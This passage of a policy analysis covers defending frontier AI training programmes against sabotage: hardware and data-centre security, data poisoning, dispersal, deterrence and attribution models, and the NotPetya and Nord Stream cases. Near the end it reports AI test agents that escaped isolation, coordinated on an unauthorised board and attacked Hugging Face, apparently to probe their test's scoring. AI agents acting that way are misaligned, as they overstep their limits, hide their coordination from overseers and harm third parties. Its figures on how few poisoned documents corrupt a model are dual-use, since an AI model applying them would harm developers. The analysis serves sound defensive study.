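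For hardware, the draft calls for approved suppliers, physical inspection, and tests for counterfeit or altered parts. Chips would also have to prove their identity and show that they are running authorised firmware before exchanging data with each other. Today's chips do not fully support this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell generation depend on the host computer's processor, and commercial security designs do not account for physical attacks on the chip. New hardware features take years to develop, so a builder cannot add them once a rival begins to look dangerous.

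IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the use of Chinese components. That would reduce opportunities for tampering, but builders who already wait years for transformers would have fewer suppliers.

All this would slow research. Inside the enclaves, nobody could write and run code interactively, since every program would need testing and a signature first. The draft allows people and AI systems to try out unreviewed code in confined machines elsewhere on the air-gapped network, which should limit the lost productivity. The task force does not expect laboratories to work like this immediately, but wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. The delay makes commercial sense, but a rival that expected the change would have a reason to attack,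 or at least to place its agents, before it happened.

### Catching tampering early

A saboteur that gets past these barriers still has to cause a long delay without being noticed. In the earlier example of a corrupted training run, noticing the fault after two days instead of 60 cut the delay by more than four fifths.

Training data is the hardest part to check. The draft standard would hold all outside data in a separate staging area until automatic screening had cleared it, and people would review what the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Experiments by Souly and colleagues help to explain why. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them would still let through the necessary 250 from a saboteur that planted 25,000. Planting that many would make the campaign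 easier to spot, but 25,000 documents are still a tiny fraction of the text on the public web.

Checking a saved model is easier. Engineers can record a cryptographic fingerprint when they save it and compare the fingerprint before they use the model again, which reveals any change in between. However, a matching fingerprint does not show that the training went well. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs vary and are difficult to predict even without faults, so engineers can mistake sabotage for bad luck. Engineers could repeat a sample of the calculations on separate machines, but this would use chips that could otherwise do new work.

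If a saboteur introduces a fault large enough to set a programme back by months, it should show up in the performance measures that developers watch during training. Smaller faults that escape notice may not cause much delay. The worst cases are probably small faults that keep recurring, because engineers may treat each one as a separate accident.

### A secure data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a level 5 facility that RAND thinks could be built with existing technology. Inference means running a trained model to answer questions or do work. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components, and the rules for exchanges between the parts, work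 as specified.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) shows how security engineers arrive at a design of this kind. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young started with a generic data centre and removed every step and feature it could do without. The resulting design tolerates delays and intermittent service, runs fixed software, has no networking, accepts few physical deliveries and needs very few people on site. They think adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

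RAND's facility would protect the confidentiality and integrity of a model's weights, its algorithms and the data it processes during use, but users would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for many other purposes. The facility could matter a great deal to a state whose armed forces relied on a particular model, because a rival would find it very hard to disable those forces by tampering with the model.

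The design would do little to protect a training programme. Researchers change their code constantly, bring in huge quantities of new data, and add chips as a project grows, and the design gets much of its security by forbidding or restricting these things. A builder could use it to protect its current model, but a saboteur could still ruin the next one. One-way data links and mathematical proofs also do not protect a building from a missile.

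### Recovering before the delay matters

Computer scientist Murat Kantarcioglu told the news site Semafor that keeping copies elsewhere is the cheapest way to protect data (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Copying between regions costs more than copying within one, but he thinks the extra safety is worth it. An AI developer has to guard each copy as strictly as the original, or a thief will target the least protected one. It also has to keep some copies out of reach of routine updates, which could otherwise replace every good copy with a corrupted one.

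The developer also needs chips to resume training on. Unless the government pools the country's surviving compute, the developer needs its own reserve. Keeping chips idle is very expensive, so a more sensible reserve is capacity that normally serves customers, under contracts that let the developer take it back in an emergency.

Power is a weak point because builders don't control much of their supply. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, warns that Chinese operatives have already entered the American grid and are embedding the means to disrupt it in a conflict. Federal cybersecurity oversight covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the system. He favours batteries, on-site generation and other modern equipment, because operators can update it against new threats and it can isolate a fault before it spreads. But China controls most of the world's battery production,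 so a builder that reduces its reliance on the grid might end up depending on equipment it cannot trust.

Data centres usually have backup generators, as Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College note in an article for the Modern War Institute. But the largest new sites need more power than ordinary backup generators can supply. Vogt and Kollars describe a proposed campus in Utah with its own nine-gigawatt power station and a dedicated gas pipeline. Such a campus would be less exposed to attacks on the public grid but would depend heavily on that one pipeline.

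Spare parts may be the most cost-effective defence, because replacements take so long to arrive. A builder with a spare stored some distance away would wait only for transport and installation. If that cut the repair time from the Gladstone report's figure of six months or more to one month, an attacker would lose most of its reason to attack.

Companies may still buy too few spares, because they pay the whole cost while the entire country benefits from deterring a rival. Gekker and colleagues argue more generally for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

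### Missiles, bunkers and dispersal

Data centres commonly have fences, vehicle barriers and blast-proof windows, which can stop an intruder or limit the damage from a car bomb. A security consultant told Jones that protection against missiles "has not been the top priority". Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which fly extremely fast and can manoeuvre in flight. Drones and slower missiles are easier to shoot down, and Gulf states have long defended their oil refineries and desalination plants against them. But debris from a drone that has been shot down can still damage a building, as happened at Amazon's site in Bahrain.

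Vogt and Kollars think that location alone gives data centres inside the United States and China some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. A state that feared for its survival might consider such an aggressive attack.

A builder could instead put its data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this can take three to five times as long as building on the surface and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Jones reports much lower figures from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas. Hall estimates that a shelter the size of an average data centre would cost about $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. That is more than $2,000 a square foot, twice the cost of a new building above ground. He expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary data centre.

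Both sides have an interest in their answer, since Hall sells bunkers and Hendrycks and colleagues want to show that no builder can escape MAIM. They are also describing different projects. Most of Hall's clients want something smaller than an average data centre, while Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind the largest supercomputer in the world, which would be much harder to cool underground and prohibitively difficult to enlarge tenfold. Hall's prices suggest that a technology company could afford a concrete shelter, but they don't show that anyone could run a gigawatt training site inside one.

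Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If an ordinary site takes two years to build and a bunker takes three to five times as long, a builder that waited for its bunker would lose four to eight years. In the simulation described earlier, a large campaign of strikes caused a delay of roughly one to five years. Stopping work to build a bunker could therefore set a builder back more than sabotage would. The builder could keep training at surface sites in the meantime, but those sites would remain exposed, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals could sabotage the bunker during construction. Insiders and hackers would still threaten the bunker after it opened.

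Dispersal means dividing the programme among several sites. In an invented example, a builder has 100 units of compute and a saboteur attacks every site, with a 10 per cent chance of destroying each. The table compares one large site with five small ones. In the last row, the builder spreads the same guards and air defences across all five, which doubles the chance of losing each one to 20 per cent.

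| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one site | Average loss | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site of 100 units | 10% | 10 units | 10% |
| Five sites of 20 units, equally well guarded | 41% | 10 units | 0.001% |
| Five sites of 20 units, less well guarded | 67% | 20 units | 0.03% |

Dispersal doesn't reduce the average loss, and may increase it, but the builder almost never loses everything. Dispersal is worthwhile against missiles, because a builder with four fifths of its compute can carry on, but it may not be against infiltration. If the five sites train a model together, an intruder at any of them might be able to corrupt the shared result, so the relevant risk is the 41 or 67 per cent chance that at least one site fails.

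Dispersal is also hard to combine with an air gap. The SL5 draft would confine each enclave to a single facility and require large transfers between enclaves to be made on encrypted drives instead of through a cable. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make training across distant sites infeasible, and ask other specialists whether long-distance links could be made safe enough. Until someone answers that, a builder may have to choose whether to protect its largest training runs from hackers or from missiles.

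### Would a rival be discouraged?

These defences can deter a rival only if it believes in them, but the builder cannot publish the details without helping an attacker. Gekker and colleagues also warn that a government that publicly names AI systems as strategic assets may draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are. They still rank a national deterrence strategy as the most important of their priorities, based on scores from a workshop of 14 experts.

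One partial solution is to publish the standard a laboratory follows and the verdict of an independent audit, but not the weak points the auditors found. The rival may distrust the verdict, particularly because AI security auditors depend on AI companies for their income. The rival would probably find its own failed attacks more convincing.

Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, a report for the Stimson Center, doubt that such failures discourage hackers. The usual case for denial in cyberspace is that good defences and quick recovery will frustrate attackers until they give up. Siebens and Pytlak reply that an army loses fighting strength in a failed assault, whereas a hacker loses at most a technique and learns something about the defences. The next attempt takes few extra resources and may be more likely to succeed.

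Suppose a successful operation is worth 100 to the saboteur, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, and there is no risk of retaliation. The first attempt costs 10, mostly to assemble a team, so it isn't worth making alone for an expected gain of 5. But if each further attempt costs 1, the team can try 20 times for 29 in total. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, and the expected gain is 64. To deter a team already in place, the builder has to make each further attempt cost more than 5 or push its chance of success below 1 per cent.

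The argument is strongest for ordinary hacking over the internet. With an air gap, the saboteur needs an insider, a tampered delivery or physical access to the site, and losing any of these is a serious setback. An agent may take years to place and, if arrested, may reveal who gave the orders. Firing a missile at the site is an act of war even if it misses. Strong network security may therefore be most useful for pushing saboteurs towards methods where failure has serious consequences for them. Siebens and Pytlak accept that the value of denial depends on how far defences raise the cost of further attacks. They doubt that the cost can rise much, but they are writing about cyber defence in general, and most organisations cannot cut themselves off from the internet as an AI laboratory might.

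Even so, denial might not deter a very frightened rival. In the first section's example, such a rival held back only if its chance of success fell below about one in eleven, and nobody can promise that level 5 defences would keep a state's chances that low.

### Disrupting attackers before they strike

Persistent engagement is an alternative to passive defence. Its supporters assume that states will compete in cyberspace constantly, regardless of threats, so they think a state should continuously monitor what its opponents' hackers are preparing and disrupt it. Siebens and Pytlak describe this as the prevailing view among many defence specialists. They quote two proponents, Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, who think cyberspace may have produced an "agreement to compete robustly short of armed conflict".

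Disruption appeals to an AI builder because it raises the cost of trying again. In the example above, having to rebuild its tools after every attempt might raise a team's cost from 1 to 6, enough to make it stop. The builder's government could also warn a laboratory about an attack still in preparation, without having to prove anything in public or threaten retaliation. These operations would be much less useful against a tampered part already in the data centre or an insider already on the payroll.

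Defences could also make the rival more afraid. Siebens and Pytlak, like Uribe and colleagues, worry that a state may mistake defensive operations in its networks for preparations to attack. Chinese officials who already feared American domination would probably assume an attack was being prepared if they found American hackers in their systems. The rival's gain from sabotage (G) would then rise as its chance of success (p) fell.

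Agreed competition also depends on both sides wanting to stay below armed conflict. That may hold for espionage and everyday disruption, but is less certain for an attack on a programme that one side considers decisive for its survival. Siebens and Pytlak want governments to set clear limits on what they will tolerate and to punish violations, instead of relying on defence and disruption alone.

### AI that finds software flaws

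Attackers and defenders can both use AI systems to search software for flaws that people have missed. Gekker and colleagues expect AI to help attackers find weaknesses and launch more attacks, and to help defenders audit their systems and write safer code. They also warn that developers who use AI to write software may spread vulnerable code more quickly.

If both sides have equally good tools, the number of flaws the attacker finds depends on how good the tools are. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws and each side's tool finds any given flaw with probability x. The defender searches first and repairs everything it finds, leaving 20 × (1 − x) flaws on average. The attacker then finds a share x of those, or 20 × x × (1 − x).

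| Chance that a tool finds a given flaw | Flaws left after repairs | Flaws the attacker finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. It is hard to know where present AI systems fall on this curve, because nobody can count the undiscovered flaws in a large system. The example assumes that the two tools find flaws independently. If they find the same ones, a defender that searches first leaves none for the attacker. But the example also assumes that repairs are immediate, which unrealistically favours the defender.

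Some parts of an AI programme can be repaired much faster than others. A developer can update its own training software quickly, but Krejsa describes the American grid as digital tools on top of analogue equipment that its designers never meant to connect to modern networks. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that attackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure. AI could therefore make a laboratory's network safer while making its power supply easier to attack.

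A leading developer can also use its newest model to find and fix flaws in its own software before rivals have a model as good. States that are falling behind have the strongest motive for sabotage, but they would have weaker tools. They could catch up by stealing the model, or by using it if the developer releases it before finishing the repairs.

Relying on AI for defence also gives the saboteur a new target. Thiergart and colleagues warn that outside code may contain material designed to deceive the AI that reviews it. They count a model that is compromised, or that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to this threat. Requiring two reviewers to approve every change would offer little protection if both were copies of the same compromised model.

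## Can the victim establish who was responsible?

A government with good intelligence services can often work out who carried out a large attack, but it may need months or years, and it may never be sure enough to punish anyone. When the target is an AI programme, the builder may not even realise it has been attacked. Both problems lower q, the probability in the saboteur's calculation that the builder will identify it as the attacker.

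### Four steps from damage to a government

The builder must first notice that something is wrong, then rule out an ordinary malfunction, identify the machines and people involved, and connect them to a government. The saboteur escapes if the builder fails at any step. Suppose the builder has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each step once it has completed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, close to the value of q in the first section's example. Even if the builder always completed the last step, this chance would rise only to 0.51.

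Investigators who complete the third step may know which machine launched an attack, where it is, who owns it and who was operating it, but still not know who was responsible, as Uribe and colleagues point out. The University of Michigan's *When Foreign Hackers Strike, When Should We Retaliate?* explains that it is often easy to trace the area an attack came from, but much harder to find out whether the hackers were working for their country. Some states exploit this by giving the work to outsiders. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article from Columbia University, tries to make this practice easier to detect.

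After a wave of attacks on Estonia's internet in 2007, Estonians at first blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The only person held to account was an ethnic Russian citizen of Estonia, who paid a fine. Even an attack from inside a military base might be the work of a rogue officer.

Uribe and colleagues add that, before retaliating, a builder would also have to consider whether the attacker intended the damage and whether the builder can prove its case to others. A spy who accidentally crashes a training run while copying a model does the same damage as a saboteur, but most governments would not think the two deserved the same response.

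### Sabotage or bad luck?

Two training runs with the same code and data can produce slightly different models. Training usually starts from random numbers, and thousands of processors working together may add up their results in a different order each time, causing tiny rounding differences that can grow. The equipment also breaks down often, so a saboteur could hide a few more failures among the ordinary ones. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, or roughly one every three hours. Engineers attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

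A run that finishes but produces a disappointing model is even harder to explain, because nobody knows exactly how good the model should have been. If test scores normally vary by two points between runs, engineers cannot tell from one run whether sabotage has lowered the score by a point. They could repeat the run several times and compare the averages, but for a frontier model each repetition might be very expensive and delay the programme further. Iran similarly mistook Stuxnet's damage for ordinary faults at first.

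Engineers are usually right to assume that a setback is an accident. Suppose that one serious setback in 1,000 is sabotage, and that investigators find a clue that is 20 times as common in sabotage as in accidents. The chance of sabotage is still only about 2 per cent. But if a rival has been making threats and the builder thinks that one setback in 20 is sabotage, the same clue raises the chance to about 51 per cent. The builder's conclusion therefore depends on its view of its rival as well as on the technical evidence. During a crisis it will recognise real sabotage sooner, but it will also be more likely to mistake a broken processor for an attack.

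### How much evidence is enough?

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, first published online in 2014, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan describe attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a puzzle that investigators either solve or fail to solve. At the tactical level, technical specialists work out how the intrusion happened. At the operational level, analysts combine the technical findings with other intelligence to understand the whole operation and the kind of organisation behind it. At the strategic level, political leaders consider who was responsible, why, and what to do about it.

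Rid and Buchanan argue that "attribution is what states make of it". A government that cares more about an incident will assign better people to it, and may reveal secret sources to persuade its allies. It also has to decide how sure it needs to be before it responds. A builder that is 70 per cent sure might reasonably expel a few diplomats, but it would be reckless to bomb a data centre.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps most when they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose investigators find two clues, each five times as likely if China carried out the attack as if Russia did. If the clues are independent, the pair is 25 times as likely if China did it. But if both are in the attackers' code, a competent forger could have planted both, and the second clue adds almost nothing. An intercepted conversation between the officials who ordered the attack would be much more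 valuable than a second clue in the code.

Jon Lindsay, an American political scientist, argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attackers find it harder to stay anonymous as their ambitions grow. A large operation against a valuable target needs more preparation and gives the attackers more opportunities to make a mistake. The victim also has more reason to pay for a long investigation. Lindsay concludes that governments' failure to deter minor hacking is weak evidence about whether they can deter a major attack. Uribe and colleagues also expect this pattern because fewer attackers are capable of the most severe attacks, though they admit that nobody knows how quickly the number falls as severity increases.

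Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, finds that states have become better at attribution and have identified who was behind much of the significant activity. This supports Lindsay, although nobody can count the attacks that victims never noticed. Lindsay's argument would apply well to an operation that got past an air gap and two-person controls at an AI laboratory, since only a few intelligence agencies could manage it. It applies less well to poisoned data on the public web or a series of minor faults. These can do serious damage over time without looking like a major attack, so the builder may never start the investigation that Lindsay expects.

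### When there are several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a formal model with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents everything it knows about what happened, such as the systems affected, the servers involved and the style of any malicious code. It can punish one or more suspects, or none. The defender benefits from punishing the culprit but ends up worse off if it punishes an innocent party.

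The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. A false alarm suggests an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about what looked like a Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to imitate such an attempt. In a detection failure, as with Stuxnet, the defender misses a real attack. In a misidentification, the defender notices the attack but suspects the wrong party. In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there.

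In the model, an attacker compares its gain with the extra risk of punishment that the attack creates. A state that might be punished anyway has less to lose by attacking. The first section's inequality ignored this possibility. To include it, let q₁ be the chance that the builder blames a particular state if that state attacks, and q₀ the chance that it blames the same state when nobody has attacked. Sabotage then pays when

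**p × G > c + (q₁ − q₀) × r × L**

The table uses the figures from the "stronger defences" case: G = 100, p = 0.3, c = 5, r = 0.5 and L = 150.

| Chance of blame after attacking (q₁) | Chance of blame when nobody attacks (q₀) | Extra expected punishment | Net gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 30 | −5 |
| 40% | 30% | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 70% | 30% | 30 | −5 |
| 90% | 80% | 7.5 | 17.5 |

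False accusations can weaken deterrence even if they never start a war. If a builder blames its rival for 90 per cent of the rival's attacks, but also for 80 per cent of the suspicious failures that nobody caused, the rival may have little reason to refrain from attacking, because it is likely to be blamed for a failure either way.

In the model, one aggressive state can also make others less likely to be punished. Suppose two states are equally likely to sabotage a programme and their attacks look the same. After an attack, the builder gives each a 50 per cent chance of being the culprit. If the first state starts attacking three times as often, the builder gives it a 75 per cent chance and the second state 25 per cent. The second state then runs less risk of punishment, so it attacks more too.

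This feedback has a limit. Suspicion depends on how often each state attacks compared with the others, so if they all double their attacks, none can hide behind the rest any better than before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, a combination of strategies that nobody wants to change. They criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia, arguing that if smaller states feel free to attack, China and Russia will find it easier to pass off their own attacks as someone else's.

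### How better detection can weaken deterrence

In this model, the defender always benefits from reducing false alarms or from detecting more attacks by a culprit it can identify correctly. But detecting more attacks can hurt the defender if the newly detected ones are hard to attribute.

Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first, it fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks, but it never mistakes an Israeli attack for a Saudi one. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, and others are unmistakably Saudi. In equilibrium, Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half.

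Iran then improves its sensors so that it detects every Israeli attack, but those it used to miss now look Saudi. This sets off a chain of changes:

1. When an attack looks Saudi, the chance that Saudi Arabia was responsible is now only about 38 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks.
2. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks whenever it can.
3. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi. Iran can be only about 62 per cent sure that Israel is responsible, so it stops retaliating for those too.
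4. Israel also attacks whenever it can.

Iran detects more attacks than before but deters nobody. The same could happen to an AI builder if it bought software to flag suspicious changes in its training runs but learned nothing about who had made them.

Clearer proof can also cause trouble. In another example, the defender sees suspicious activity after 75 per cent of attacks, but also after 25 per cent of occasions when nobody has attacked. It will retaliate only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that there was an attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. Out of 100 opportunities, the defender sees suspicious activity after about 19 of the 25 attacks and about 19 of the 75 non-attacks. Suspicious activity therefore makes the defender 50 per cent sure of an attack, which is just enough for it to retaliate.

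Investigators then discover a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and find it in a quarter of its attacks. At the old rate of attack, about six of the 19 real signals would now be certain, leaving about 13 ambiguous ones alongside the 19 false alarms. Better evidence of some attacks therefore makes the remaining signals less convincing. An ambiguous signal would mean only a 40 per cent chance of an attack, which is too low for retaliation, so the attacker can attack more often. In the new equilibrium, it takes a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

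These results depend on attackers knowing roughly what the defender can detect, so a secret improvement in detection cannot weaken deterrence. The model also leaves out a major benefit of detection for AI programmes. Engineers who find tampering can repair the damage, whoever was responsible. A builder should therefore keep its alarms on, but it should collect evidence about who was on the network as well as evidence that something had gone wrong.

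A defender can also do better by deciding on its response beforehand. In a third example, a defender that decides after each incident retaliates half the time, whether its evidence is moderate or strong, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. If the defender can bind itself in advance, it does best to retaliate three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence. This deters the attacker whenever the attacker has little to gain. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), a plain-language essay by the same three researchers, had already argued for combining firm retaliation with patience.

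### Attackers who imitate someone else

An attacker in a false-flag operation leaves evidence that points to another party. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, the best state to imitate is one that attacks often, because the victim already suspects it. Imitation also works better if the victim can easily detect and identify that state's real attacks. When the evidence points to such a state, the victim has little reason to look further.

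According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was a natural suspect after its attack on Sony Pictures in 2014. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

A state with a bad reputation can benefit from this as well, since it can claim it was framed. Baliga and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks traced to China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of thefts from American military networks in the early 2000s. The hackers took flight-planning software and helicopter specifications, but doubts about who was responsible kept the United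 States from retaliating.

China would be the obvious suspect if someone sabotaged an American AI programme, which makes it the best state for other saboteurs to imitate. One of them could be Russia, which Delaney thinks may have a stronger motive than China. If Russia delayed American AI and Washington punished China for it, Russia would benefit from both the delay and the punishment.

### When the victim knows but says nothing

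Baliga and colleagues assume that a defender who is sure of the culprit wants to retaliate. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) drop that assumption in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*. Their "blame game" has one attacker and one victim. The attacker is vulnerable if the victim can hurt it by blaming it, either because the accusation itself is damaging or because the victim can strike back. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable.

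A victim that lacks this knowledge has to gamble. If it accuses a vulnerable attacker, it gains. If it accuses one that it cannot hurt, it looks weak or invites further attacks. Saying nothing also has a cost, because the public may be angry. Blame is worthwhile when the chance that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

**(cost of a failed accusation − cost of silence) ÷ (gain from a successful accusation + cost of a failed accusation)**

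Suppose, using invented figures, that a failed accusation loses the victim 60 points, silence loses it 10, and a successful accusation gains it 40. The victim should accuse if the chance of success is above (60 − 10) ÷ (40 + 60) = 50 per cent. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 40, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. A government under pressure after a spectacular attack on its leading AI laboratory would therefore make accusations it would otherwise consider too risky.

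An attacker that is vulnerable to blame is deterred if the victim is likely enough to blame it and it would lose more from the blame than it would gain from the attack. An attacker that blame cannot hurt always attacks, however good the victim's forensics are. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution, and does better to reduce the attacker's gain or increase its loss. This conclusion is stronger than Baliga and colleagues', partly because the blame game has only one suspect. A builder with several rivals must know which one attacked to punish the right one.

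The blame game helps explain why victims sometimes keep quiet. Syria did not immediately acknowledge Israel's attack on its reactor in 2007, let alone blame Israel. After North Korea's attack on Sony, the United States had no comparable target to hit in return, and imposed largely symbolic sanctions. Some security experts doubted the accusation against North Korea until the FBI released more evidence. Governments have a reason to exaggerate how well they can trace attacks, because the claim itself may deter attackers, so outsiders are right to ask for proof.

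### NotPetya and the Nord Stream pipelines

The investigations of two large attacks went very differently. NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017, disabled computers around the world, including those of the shipping company Maersk. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but victims had no reliable way to recover their files. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. On 26 September 2022, underwater explosions broke three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany.

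| Attack | Time to public attribution | Evidence offered | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; Britain and the United States did so after nearly eight months | At first, little beyond the conclusion; in 2020, a detailed American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers | Sanctions and criminal charges |
| Nord Stream | Germany issued an arrest warrant for a Ukrainian man after about 21 months | Traces of explosives, and evidence about a hired yacht and its crew | Arrests in Italy and Poland in 2025; Italy extradited one suspect to Germany, and a Polish court refused to hand over another |

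NotPetya fits Lindsay's argument. It was among the most destructive cyberattacks ever, and several governments agreed that Russia was responsible, despite its denials. The American indictment named individual officers and accused members of the same group of the Olympic attack. But the punishment was small compared with the damage, and the officers were safe in Russia. Edwards and colleagues' model explains the small punishment better than a lack of evidence does, because the United States knew who was responsible but had few ways of hurting Russia that it was willing to use.

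The Nord Stream investigation was slower, although the first two steps were easy. Seismologists recorded the explosions, and European leaders were talking of sabotage within about a day. It was harder to identify the people responsible and connect them to a government. Many Western commentators initially suspected Russia, while Russia blamed Britain and the United States. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without naming a culprit. German prosecutors came to suspect a group of Ukrainians, but Ukraine's government denied involvement, and three years after the explosions no Western government had formally blamed another state.

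The case shows that investigators may not be able to tell quickly who carried out a physical attack. They can often trace a missile by its path and wreckage, but divers or a small team on land can leave much less evidence. A builder that found explosives damage at a data centre's power station might face the same long investigation, and the answer might be unwelcome. Germany was one of Ukraine's main supporters, and if it had retaliated against Russia in 2022, it would have punished a state that its own prosecutors later did not suspect.

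### An attack with no state behind it

From 11 to 13 July 2026, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that four days later, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had likely been responsible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the outside world while it tested their hacking skills.

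METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

An investigator who correctly traced the attack to OpenAI's machines would have completed the third step, but could not have completed the fourth, connecting them to a government, because no government was responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese AI laboratory, Chinese investigators would have found a large, well-coordinated attack from one of America's leading AI companies, at a time when American think tanks were discussing sabotage. An American explanation that the agents were trying to understand a test would have sounded like a poor excuse.

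The incident also weakens one of Lindsay's reasons for expecting large attacks to be traceable. A large operation used to suggest that many skilled people had worked on it, and so that a state was probably involved. Hundreds of AI agents can now carry out an operation of that size without any government planning it. But OpenAI could identify its agents quickly because it had records of what they had done. Rival governments might avoid a dangerous mistake if AI companies kept such records and had a trusted way to share them after an incident.

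### Punishing whoever benefited

David Blagden of the University of Exeter argues in *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (2020) that a victim can retaliate without identifying the attacker. Punishment has to hurt an attacker's interests, he says, and those may be easier to discover than its identity. A state that uses an attack to change its victim's behaviour has to reveal what change it wants. The victim can then threaten that interest. For instance, if an unknown NATO member attacked Russia, Russia could retaliate against something all NATO members value.

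Blagden's main example is Stuxnet. Iran could not be sure whether the United States, Israel or one of their allies had attacked it, but it knew that all of them wanted to slow its nuclear programme. It later struck several of them, through its allies Hezbollah and Hamas and through cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Blagden blames Iran's failure to deter attacks on its military weakness rather than on the attackers' anonymity. Israel and the United States bombed Iran openly in 2025, which is consistent with his explanation but also shows that striking several suspects did not deter them.

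Punishing every suspect can deter sabotage even when most of the suspects are innocent, because each state knows that it will be punished if it attacks. But this works only if an apparent attack is unlikely without that state's involvement. Suppose that each suspect loses 150 when punished, and that punishment is certain after any apparent attack. If there is a 10 per cent chance of an apparent attack without a particular state's involvement, that state adds 0.9 × 150 = 135 to its expected losses by attacking. If the chance is 70 per cent, because others are likely to attack or the victim often mistakes accidents for sabotage, it adds only 45.

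Blagden acknowledges that a third party could exploit this policy. Russia might attack American forces in Asia in a way that seemed to benefit China, hoping that the United States and China would fight. He also accepts that a victim might mistake an accident for an attack. His answer to both problems is that an innocent state can publicly give up whatever it gained. If a suspect refuses to do so, the victim can treat it as guilty, and if it agrees, the victim can move on to the next most likely suspect.

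This answer does not work well for AI sabotage. A state accused of attacking to gain territory can decline the territory, but a state accused of sabotage cannot give its rival back six lost months. It could pause its own AI programme for six months, but an innocent state would resent giving up so much over an attack it did not commit. It might also suspect that the builder had invented the attack to slow it down. The builder would clearly be tempted to do so, since it could use an ordinary failed training run to demand concessions.

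A victim can also infer much less about the culprit from interests when the aim is delay. Every competitor benefits when a leading AI programme loses time, whether the cause is sabotage, a faulty batch of chips or a mistake by the engineers. The method would have failed completely in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were apparently trying to understand a scoring system and no state's interests explained what they did. Blagden himself says his approach is about coercion, and that covert attackers may try to hide their purpose among many possible ones.

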